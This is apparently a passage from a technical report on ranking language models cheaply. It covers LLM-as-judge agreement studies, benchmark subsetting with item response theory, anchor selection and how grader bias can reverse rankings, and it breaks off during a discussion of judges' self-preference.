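The correlation also depends on how widely the systems' scores are spread. Suppose that AutoEval misses each system's live score by about 5 points. If the systems' scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, the correlation between AutoEval and live scores will be 0.995. Among a group of leading systems with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will be only 0.71, even though AutoEval is just as accurate. The overall figure supports Arena's suggested use, which is to pick a shortlist from a large pool before running a full evaluation.

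### The earlier record

Before these results, the largest test of judges as rankers was JuStRank, by Gera and colleagues. Eight reward models and ten language models scored 63 systems' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Each language model judged in four ways: with a number from 0 to 100, with one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", with the probability of answering "yes" to whether the response was good, and by comparing the response with one from GPT-4. Counting each language model as four judges, there were 48 judges, which gave 1.5 million scores. Gera and colleagues compared the judges' rankings with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts.

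The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a tau of 0.83, so it reversed about 8.5% of pairs. Size made little difference. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, and the small GPT-4o-mini reached 0.81, the same as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The form of the verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of judge. Numbers and labels worked best overall, and comparisons with GPT-4's answer worked worse for every language model except GPT-4o.

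These taus somewhat overstate how well judges would do in practice. For each model, Gera and colleagues list the combination of judging and averaging methods that best matched the reference ranking, and an evaluator without a reference would sometimes choose a worse one. The 63 systems also covered a wide range of ability, which makes them easier to rank. Han and Kim used a single prompt to rank nine popular systems from 2025, and ties in quality are more common in such a group, so their lower median is not a sign that judges have got worse since 2024.

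### Ranking by correct answers

Arena's votes record what people like, but many evaluators care more about whether the answers are right. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether a judge's preferences can recover a ranking by accuracy. They took five benchmarks with known answers and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, so that every system had to write out a reply. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared two replies to the same question without the answer key and picked the one it rated more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt turned these choices into a Bradley–Terry ranking and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

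| Benchmark | Systems | Pairs reversed | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 12 | 4 of 66 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27 | 26 of 351 | 0.85 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 6 of 78 | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 4 of 45 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 11 of 55 | 0.60 |

Slides by Remeli and Hardt for the ICML conference put tau above 0.79 on all benchmarks, but the rank distance they give for SimpleQA, 20% of pairs, corresponds to a tau of 0.6. Agreement is good on the other four benchmarks, though the rankings exclude the closest pairs. Whenever two systems were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, Remeli and Hardt removed one of them, which excluded 22% of the systems on average. They checked and found that this had little effect.

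On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, fewer than any of the systems it was judging. When Remeli and Hardt had it grade each reply on its own as correct or incorrect, it reversed the order of 21 of the 55 pairs of systems. Having it compare two replies at a time roughly halved the number of reversals. Two other weak judges also did better with comparisons, though a third, Gemma 3 27B, did better grading single replies. OpenAI's o3, a strong judge that answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, ranked the systems slightly better with single-reply grades than with comparisons.

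This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that weak judges gain from pairwise grading. Gera and colleagues found the opposite for most of their judges, but they compared every system with a single fixed opponent, while Remeli and Hardt compared the systems with one another. Remeli and Hardt also collected about two to five times as many verdicts as pointwise grading would have needed.

A judge can rank systems on questions it can't answer partly because it can spot a careless reply without knowing the correct answer. In almost 58% of the comparisons, both replies were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. The judge's choices in these cases still produced a ranking with an average tau of 0.68. Remeli and Hardt traced some of this agreement to "echo", where a system fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself, which weaker systems did more often.

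Remeli and Hardt confirmed the cause with an experiment on 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard, this time with o3 as the judge. When both replies were right or both wrong, o3 preferred reply A 65% of the time. Adding repeated text to A cut that to 29%, and adding it to B instead raised it to 81%. When only one reply was correct, the repetition had no clear effect. So the judge used correctness when it could, and otherwise used repetition, which happened to go with low accuracy. It would not have that clue if all the systems ended their replies cleanly, and a developer could train a system to remove such signs of weakness without making it more accurate. They did not test systems that had been tuned to win comparisons.

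### What a faster judge loses on single items

Several recent studies examine single verdicts rather than rankings, but they show where a cheap judge makes its mistakes. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models. A decision model reads a text and a question with fixed answers, such as "A or B?", and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything, which makes it fast and cheap. Jev, made by TypeSafe, was the first to be called a decision model. Subramanian compared the 14 with four generative judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning.

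On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is correct, the decision models picked the correct answer 66.6% to 84.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning and beat Haiku by a wide margin, but were about ten points behind Opus. Six of the decision models predicted human ratings of helpfulness about as well as the generative judges did, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 compared with 0.43 to 0.44, and overlapping confidence intervals.

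Subramanian found five decision models "statistically indistinguishable" from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on five benchmarks. But the samples had only a few hundred items, so differences as large as 6.6 points counted as indistinguishable. The five models may well be about as good as GPT-5.6, but the test could not rule out a gap that would matter to some evaluators. On long inputs, even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

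If a pairwise judge is right with probability *q* whichever system wrote the better answer, it multiplies every lead by 2*q* − 1, which is Youden's J for this case. That factor is 0.89 for Opus, which is 94.7% accurate; 0.69 for d1-ultra, the most accurate decision model on JudgeBench; and 0.33 for Kev-4B, the least accurate. The number of comparisons needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of the factor, so an evaluator would need about 1.7 times as many with d1-ultra as with Opus, and about seven times as many with Kev-4B. A judge that costs a tenth as much per comparison would still be good value, as long as its errors don't favour one system.

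### The effect of a reference answer

An evaluator can also make the judge's task easier by supplying an answer to compare against. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short answer to each prompt, then asked the decision models only whether a response's final answer agreed with it. On JudgeBench, 11 of the 14 decision models then scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, too close to the scores of Opus and GPT-5.6 with reasoning for the test to distinguish them.

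The saving is largest when many responses share a prompt. In another test, each judge picked the best of 16 responses, and Subramanian counted how often its choice was correct. Unlike the generative judges, the decision models had the reference answer.

| Judge | JudgeBench, no reference answer | JudgeBench, with reference answer | Best of 16 | Cost per prompt (best of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
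| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 87.2% | – |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% | 90.8% | $0.0051 |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% | 90.6% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | – | 75.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | – | 74.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | – | 91.2% | $0.0827 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | – | 94.6% | $0.1308 |

For a thousand prompts, that is about $5 with Jev, $83 with GPT-5.6 and $131 with Opus. Jev's price includes the reference answer, which GPT-5.6 writes once and all sixteen responses share. A leaderboard can also reuse its reference answers, so each further system adds only cheap comparisons and the saving per system grows with the number of systems.

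GPT-5.6 supplies most of the intelligence in this arrangement by writing the reference answers. Without them, the best decision model fell 8.4 points short of GPT-5.6 with reasoning on the best-of-16 task. The method also depends on prompts having one right answer, as all those in the best-of-16 figures do. If GPT-5.6's answer is wrong, the judge will mark correct answers wrong, which most hurts the systems that are better than GPT-5.6. An evaluator ranking the newest and strongest systems should therefore trust machine-written references less than the averages would justify.

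Where no reference answer is available, letting the judge reason recovers much of the loss. Subramanian compared Kev-4B with an ordinary language model of the same size, Qwen3.5-4B. Without reasoning, the two were equally good on four of five benchmarks. With reasoning, Qwen reached 84.0% on JudgeBench, about 16 points more than Kev-4B scored even with a checklist of yes/no questions. But Qwen then took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

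*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gain with less computation. It tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better. Reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples into the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and used eight times as much, since the model had to read the examples again for every item. A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4-billion model's accuracy on reasoning items from 77% to 86% but did not help the smallest model. On the hard chat items, the smallest model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with or without reasoning.

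### How small can the judge be?

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how small a reliable judge can be, using 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two systems, one strong and one weaker, answered questions from eight benchmarks in maths, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the system's solution, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. A program that compared the system's final answer with the correct one supplied the reference verdicts. Each judge usually ran twice, once with a limit of ten output tokens and once with a limit of 8,192, and gave 64,824 verdicts each time.

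Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy, at 89.6%. Two models little more than a quarter of its size were only slightly less accurate. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.2%, and Qwen3-4B reached 87.8%. Qwen3-1.7B still reached 86.0%. Accuracy fell quickly below that size, to 76.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 65.5% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

On the GSM8K maths problems, accuracy near 90% is about what a grader would get by marking every solution correct without reading it. The stronger system solved 95% of the problems and the weaker one 82%, so such a grader would have been right 89% of the time. The best judges did better, scoring 92% to 97% on maths. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they scored only 76% to 80%, even though they were given the correct answer.

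The best amount of reasoning depended on the subject. On maths problems, 8 of the 13 judges that ran in both settings did better with ten tokens than with thousands, presumably because comparing two numbers takes little reasoning. On general reasoning problems, 8 of the 13 did better with thousands. Qwen3-4B went from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. A setting that works for a small judge on maths may therefore not work on other subjects.

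The order of the judges also changed with the task. Laddha and colleagues had the same models rate 80 MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 5, with no correct answer to consult, and compared their ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4, the best at checking answers, dropped to ninth place with a correlation of only 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. Even that is only moderate agreement with the larger models, and the comparison doesn't measure agreement with people. Phi-4's drop supports what Chandak and colleagues' experiment suggested, that success at checking answers against a key poorly predicts success at other kinds of judging.

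### Are newer judges better?

These weaknesses may fade as models improve, since general ability seems to carry over to judging among decision models. Subramanian found that judging accuracy had correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 with two general leaderboards that contain no judging tasks. Without the weak Kev models, the correlations dropped to 0.78 and 0.89, which are still high enough to help in choosing a judge. But nearly all of that accuracy was measured on benchmarks where one response is demonstrably better.

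*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question that has no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

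Nineteen models released between October 2025 and August 2026 scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and Baig and colleagues found that no other model was distinguishable from chance. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and several other models released after Fable 5 did no better than the older ones, which suggests that general progress is not enough to produce this kind of judgment.

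Even the 60% could be luck, since the best of nineteen graders guessing at random on 92 pairs would be expected to score about 60%. The stronger evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its accuracy rose with the effort it was allowed, from 48% to 60% when it compared two proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. None of the other four models Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both formats.

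Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Each proposal had been written in response to a question, and the models gave too much weight to how well it answered that question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs.

The reference ranking also has weaknesses. Before the discussions, and without selection for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so for most pairs of proposals there was no expert ranking to reproduce. They had spent at most 90 minutes on fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% is an estimate of how often quick expert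 judgments agree once doubtful cases are removed, and a model that assessed the proposals more thoroughly than the researchers did might score lower as a result.

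## Can fewer test items or comparisons give the same ranking?

Evaluators can also save money by keeping the grader they trust and running each system on fewer items or comparing fewer pairs of systems. The smaller test's ranking is then compared with that of the full test, graded in the same way. A perfect match shows that the smaller test can replace the full one, but not that the full test ranks the systems correctly.

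### Random subsets

The simplest method is to draw some items at random and run every system on them. If a system passes a share *p* of all *N* items, its score on *n* random ones varies around *p* with a variance of about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

For a system that passes 70% of a very large test, the standard deviation of its score on a random sample is 6.5 percentage points with 50 items and 3.2 with 200. The ranking of systems usually varies less than their scores because they all answer the same items, so if the sample is easy, they all score too high.

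Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, tested whether half of an 899-item benchmark of specialist knowledge would rank systems the same way as the full set. They drew half of the items a thousand times, keeping the balance of disciplines, and re-ranked the ten best of 42 systems each time. The average Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.89, which means that on average two or three of the 45 pairs of systems changed order. The system that led by 3.25 points on the full test stayed first in 94% of the draws. Jin and colleagues call these figures preliminary and warn that even 899 items cannot distinguish systems whose scores differ by less than about two points.

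Matching the full test's ranking is also easier than it looks, because every item in the half-size test is also in the full one. The bracket in the formula accounts for this overlap and equals one half here. But an evaluator usually wants to know how the systems would do on new questions of the same kind, and the full test is only a sample of those. For that purpose, the bracket drops out of the formula and the variance doubles.

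### Items that separate systems

An item helps to rank two systems only if one passes it and the other fails. Ten systems form 45 pairs. An item that all ten pass separates none of these pairs, one that nine pass separates 9, and one that five pass separates 25, which is the maximum. With many systems, an item that a share *p* of them pass separates about 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, which is 50% when half of the systems pass and 18% when 90% do.

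This only helps if the better systems tend to be the ones that pass. An item with a wrong answer key might split the systems evenly and still reveal nothing about their ability. Item response theory, a family of models from psychological testing, allows for this. It gives each system an ability θ, and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

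With *a* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the item as the opponent. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability, and it is near zero for an item with a wrong answer key.

The model also shows how much an item contributes to measuring ability. Let *p* now be one system's chance of passing. If its ability rises by a small amount δ, that chance rises by *a p*(1 − *p*)δ. The result of a single attempt has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the first by the second, per unit of ability, and squaring gives the item's *information*:

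$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

This is again greatest at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.95 it is about a fifth of the maximum, so an evaluator needs about five times as many such items for the same precision. Information from several items adds up only if ability is the only thing linking their results. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong post, points out that real benchmark items don't meet this condition, so each further item adds less than the formula implies.

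To shorten a benchmark this way, an evaluator collects many earlier systems' right and wrong answers, fits *a* and *b* for each item, and keeps the items with the most information. A new system answers only those items. The evaluator estimates the system's θ from those answers and uses the fitted model to predict its chance of passing each skipped item.

Two early projects built on this idea. According to Wang and colleagues, tinyBenchmarks (2024) used it to pick 100 representative items, and metabench (2025) used the results of about 5,000 systems to predict full scores with an average error of 1.5 points. They then compared metabench's method with random selection on GSM8K. The typical error was 3.5 points for metabench and 3.7 for random selection with 50 items, and 0.96 and 1.04 with 500 items. Both methods used a fitted curve to turn subset scores into full scores, so choosing the items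 carefully had added little. Wang and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly recombines the best subsets found so far, reduced the errors to 2.8 and 0.38. But it was tested on systems from the same pool, and with the same range of scores, as those used for the search.

### Fewer tasks for AI agents

Shorter tests matter most for AI agents, because a single task can take a long series of model calls. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 to run one agent on 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score depends on both its model and its *scaffold*, the software around the model that handles tools, memory and retries.

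Ndzomga took task-by-task results from eight benchmarks and kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This selection did not use results from the agents being ranked. Depending on the test, those agents were single agents, a random fifth of all agents, agents using an unseen scaffold, or later submissions. The table gives Spearman correlations with the full ranking for seven of the benchmarks, averaged over these tests. It also gives results for random subsets with the same number of tasks, and the last column shows the worst single random draw.

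| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Mid-range tasks | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
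| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On Terminal-Bench, which had 101 agents and five attempts per task, mid-range tasks did no better than random ones. Mid-range tasks helped most on smaller and noisier records, such as Online Mind2Web with its 22 agents. Much of the gain came from leaving out tasks that almost every agent failed. Over all the benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.64 for the hardest tasks, 0.89 for the easiest and 0.91 for mid-range tasks. The method needs enough mid-range tasks. On the eighth benchmark, SciCode, only 4 of 65 tasks qualified, and the correlation fell to 0.74.

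The kept tasks make up 30% to 56% of each full test, and this overlap raises the correlations, as it does in Jin and colleagues' figures. Running only the kept tasks still saves about $447 per agent at median prices on the six benchmarks with cost data. Five to fifteen agents must first run the full test to establish the pass rates.

### Why the order outlasts the scores

Ndzomga also predicted each agent's full score from the subset. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90) when the tests left out one agent at a time, but only 65% when they left out a whole scaffold. The Spearman rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. These figures use the best selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, tau for an unseen scaffold was 0.73, so about one pair of agents in seven was reversed.

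An error that shifts all the scores equally or stretches the gaps between them makes the predicted scores wrong but doesn't change the ranking. Suppose a new scaffold raises pass rates by ten points on the kept tasks but by only two points on the rest. Predictions based on older agents will then overrate every agent that uses the new scaffold by a similar amount, so the order among those agents will stay the same. Agents with an older scaffold won't be overrated in this way, so comparisons between the two groups can still be wrong.

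### Stronger and less familiar systems

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 systems. Each new system answered only 50 items, and the methods could also learn from older systems' results on the full benchmark. One test split the systems into old and new at random, and the other used the weaker half as the old systems and the top 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error in the predicted score, in points.

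| Method | Similar systems | Stronger systems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory, as in tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from the older systems how results on the 50 items relate to the full score. For systems similar to the older ones, it was one of the best methods and beat several that use carefully chosen items. For stronger systems, its error was almost three times that of the plain average. Adding items barely helped the regression, which was still off by 11.1 points with 200 items, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

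AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) performed better. It predicts a new system's result on every item, then corrects the average prediction using its errors on the 50 items the system did answer. For stronger systems, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though its error was only 13% lower. Averaging the results on 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points, which was lower than that of any method using 50.

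These errors in scores differed between systems. If a method had underrated every strong system equally, it would still have ranked them correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each new system's pattern of right and wrong answers resembled those of the older systems. With almost every method except the plain average, less similar systems tended to have larger errors. A system with unusual strengths can therefore swap ranks with a more conventional one.

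Items chosen by their past pass rates can also become less informative as systems improve. If earlier systems passed an item half the time and a new generation passes it 95% of the time, the item has lost four fifths of its information. Ndzomga recommends a full run after any large jump in capability.

### Checkpoints of one model

Developers often have to choose among slightly different versions of one model. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) studies this problem for models that take images as well as text, comparing two ways of choosing 5% of the items. The plain method keeps the items on which models' results vary most. The paper's own method also groups similar items, keeps one from each group, and gives some preference to items that depend on the image. On models not used in the selection, the average Spearman correlation with the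 full ranking was 0.906 for the plain method and 0.925 for the paper's own.

Ok and colleagues then fine-tuned small models at 8 or 12 different learning rates, or saved eight checkpoints from one training run, and ranked the resulting versions. Their method's lead over the plain method averaged 0.082, about four times as much as before. When they repeated one experiment with three random seeds, the lead ranged from 0.04 to 0.28. The ranking of closely related models evidently depends far more on which items are in the subset. All the checkpoints of a single model may pass an item that separates one company's models from another's.

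The comparison also left out sets of checkpoints that the full test could not rank consistently, so checkpoints in practice may be even harder to rank than the ones it included. The full test is safer for a final choice between checkpoints.

### Predicting scores from other benchmarks

An evaluator can also skip a benchmark altogether and predict the result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the cells in this table had a score. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the others:

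1. It converts each percentage score *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. It makes a first estimate for each empty cell from the model's average level and the benchmark's average level.
3. It gives every model two numbers and every benchmark two numbers, multiplies them in pairs, and adds the products as a correction. It fits these numbers to the known scores.
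4. It converts the result back to an ordinary score.

Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so two numbers per model can summarise much of the variation in them. In the largest blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The first is general ability, and the second separates coding and long-document tasks from competition maths and web research.

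Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, and BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They then ranked the models on each benchmark, using the predictions in place of the hidden scores.

| True gap between two models | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Any | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% |

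Some of these pairs include one real score, which makes them easier to order. Even so, among pairs with a true gap of five points or more, about one in thirteen came out reversed. Some of these reversals may be due to the published scores used as the reference, which come from developers and outside testers who used different settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the test software alone can move a score by more than five points.

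They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only older models and a few of each new model's own results. The median error was 4.8 points with five known results and 2.6 with ten, but these medians count the known results as predictions with zero error. A model needed only 21 scores to be included in the test, and if ten of those were known, almost half of its errors would automatically be zero.

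This kind of prediction estimates what a model with a given general profile would normally score, so it can miss a weakness that the other benchmarks don't test. Finding such weaknesses is often the reason for running a specialised test. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method that uses models' stored answers instead of their scores, and works even if the models answered different questions. Answers contain more detail than scores, so this method may capture more of what makes a model unusual.

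### One opponent instead of all of them

The usual way to reduce the number of comparisons in pairwise grading is to compare every system with one fixed opponent, the *anchor*. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the ranking of 22 systems on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. Comparing all 231 pairs took 173,250 verdicts per judge, while using a single anchor takes about a tenth as many. Because five judges graded all the pairs, the researchers could try each system as the anchor and compare the resulting ranking with the same judge's full ranking.

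With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average tau was 0.90. The best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked system, with a tau of 0.957 (5 reversed pairs). The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 systems, with a tau of 0.818 (21 reversed pairs).

o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When all the others lose, the comparison does little to show which of them is better, just as an exam question that nobody can answer doesn't help to rank the students. A very weak anchor wastes prompts in the same way because everyone beats it. If the judge records only wins and losses, a prompt on which a share *p* of the systems beat the anchor separates about 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, the same formula as for test items. The best anchor is therefore one that the other systems beat about half the time.

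The judges in this study also distinguished clear wins from slight ones, which recovers some information. Even so, two systems received different verdicts against o3 only 45% of the time, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. An evaluator can estimate this rate in advance, and in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors.

The right anchor depends on the systems being compared. The anchor for a group of leading systems should also be a leading system. If the question is whether a new version beats the old one, the old version is the natural anchor. With only three systems, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than comparing each system with an outside anchor.

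Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. They conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Comparing the ranges exaggerates the anchor's effect, because there were 22 anchors and only five judges, but the standard deviations are also similar, at about 0.06 for anchors and 0.07 for judges. Comparing every pair of models removes the error due to the anchor but not the error due to the judge. Even with all 173,250 verdicts, DeepSeek-V3 put about a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order from Arena's voters, who had judged a different and broader set of prompts.

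## How can a grader that is right on most items reverse the order?

A grader's bias is the difference between the score a system can expect from the grader and the score it can expect from the reference. Whether it changes a ranking depends on how it differs between systems. For two systems A and B,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (\text{bias}_A - \text{bias}_B)$$

If a grader biases two systems' scores by the same amount, their order stays the same, however large the bias. The order reverses only if the grader raises the worse system's score, relative to the better system's, by more than the better system's true lead.

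A judge can bias two systems' scores by different amounts without changing their order. Lee and colleagues' judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, and it narrowed the gap but left the better system ahead. A better-than-chance pass/fail judge can reverse the order only if its error rates differ between systems.

### Ninety per cent agreement and the wrong winner

Suppose that A answers 80% of items correctly and B 78%. A judge passes 95% of the correct answers from either system. It fails 80% of A's wrong answers but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing. On 1,000 items, the expected results are:

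| | Correct answers | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Score | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 800 | 760 | 40 | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| System B | 780 | 741 | 66 | 80.7% | 89.5% |

The judge wrongly fails 40 of A's answers and wrongly passes 40, so the errors cancel and the bias is zero. It wrongly fails 39 of B's answers and wrongly passes 66, which raises B's score by 2.7 points. A's true lead is 2 points, so B scores 0.7 points higher than A under the judge.

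If the judge had also failed 80% of B's wrong answers, B would have scored 78.5%. Wrongly passing another 15 of B's 1,000 answers is therefore enough to eliminate A's lead. An evaluator who compared the judge with expert labels would find that they agreed on about 90% of items for both systems, and might see no reason to worry.

A larger test makes matters worse. If the two systems' results are independent, the chance that each grader puts A first is roughly:

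| Items per system | Perfect grader | This judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 35% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With 100,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for B's lead would run from about 0.35 to 1.05 points. This interval accounts only for sampling noise, so the result would look more conclusive than it is.

### Two worst cases

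Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) worked out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* how badly an accurate judge can distort a ranking. In their first result, the judge answers each item itself, and a system passes if its answer matches the judge's. They assume that each item has only two possible answers and that every system is right wherever the judge is right, so the judge is strictly worse than the systems it grades.

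Say the judge is right on 80% of items. Every system is also right on those items and passes them. On the other 20%, the judge is wrong. A system that answers correctly there contradicts the judge and fails, while a system that makes the same mistake passes. A system with accuracy *a* therefore scores

$$0.8 + (1 - a)$$

The judge gives systems with true accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95% scores of 95%, 90% and 85%, reversing their order. It agrees with the truth on exactly 80% of items for each system, so comparing agreement rates across systems would not reveal the problem.

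Real judges seldom meet both premises. The second is fairly realistic, since Dorner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the better of two classifiers is mostly right on the items the weaker one gets right. But most tests allow more than two answers, so a system and a judge can both be wrong in different ways. To test a realistic case, they ranked the ten best systems on a public leaderboard using Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, as the answer key. Llama's answers were 79% accurate, and the resulting order was badly scrambled but not reversed. Llama was also one of the ten systems, so it scored 100% against its own answers.

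Most judges also read the system's answer before deciding, and can sometimes identify a correct answer they would not have produced themselves. In Remeli and Hardt's test, even gpt-oss-20b, which could answer few of the SimpleQA questions correctly, put most pairs of systems in the right order.

Dorner and colleagues' second result concerns the agreement rate *r*, the share of items on which the judge's verdict is correct. The judge is wrong on a share 1 − *r* of a system's items. If all these errors are wrongly passed answers, the system's score is too high by 1 − *r*. If they are all wrongly failed answers, it is too low by the same amount. In the worst case, one system gets only the first kind of error and its rival only the second. The judge's order is then certain to be right only if

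$$\text{true gap} > 2(1-r)$$

This assumes that *r* is the same for every system, that there are enough items to remove the noise, and that each system gives enough right and wrong answers for the errors to fall entirely on one side. At 90% agreement, only gaps above 20 points are safe from reversal. For a two-point gap between leading systems, agreement must be above 99%.

Judges usually do much better than this bound. The agreement among the *ComplexIF* judges would guarantee the order only for gaps above 11 to 14 points, yet their rankings were almost the same. The worst case requires a judge to make nearly all its errors in favour of one system and against the other, but most errors affect all systems in roughly similar proportions. Still, the bound shows that a high agreement rate alone is not enough to trust a ranking of close systems, so an evaluator also needs to know whether the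 judge favours something about a particular system.

### Judges that grade their own answers

A judge might favour a system because both are the same model. *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, a study of twelve judges that Arena published in September 2026, found that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people preferred those responses. If voters chose a model's reply in 40% of its battles, for example, a judge with that tendency would choose its own reply in 68%.

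Only part of this difference is bias, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better and the voters missed it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate the two explanations. Much of the self-preference was deserved. Harmful self-preference remained on items that the judge itself got wrong, where it tended to accept its own mistake.

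For open-ended questions with no answer key, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality:

1. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions.
2. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.
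3. Each of the twenty models compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues recorded how often it picked its own answer both times.
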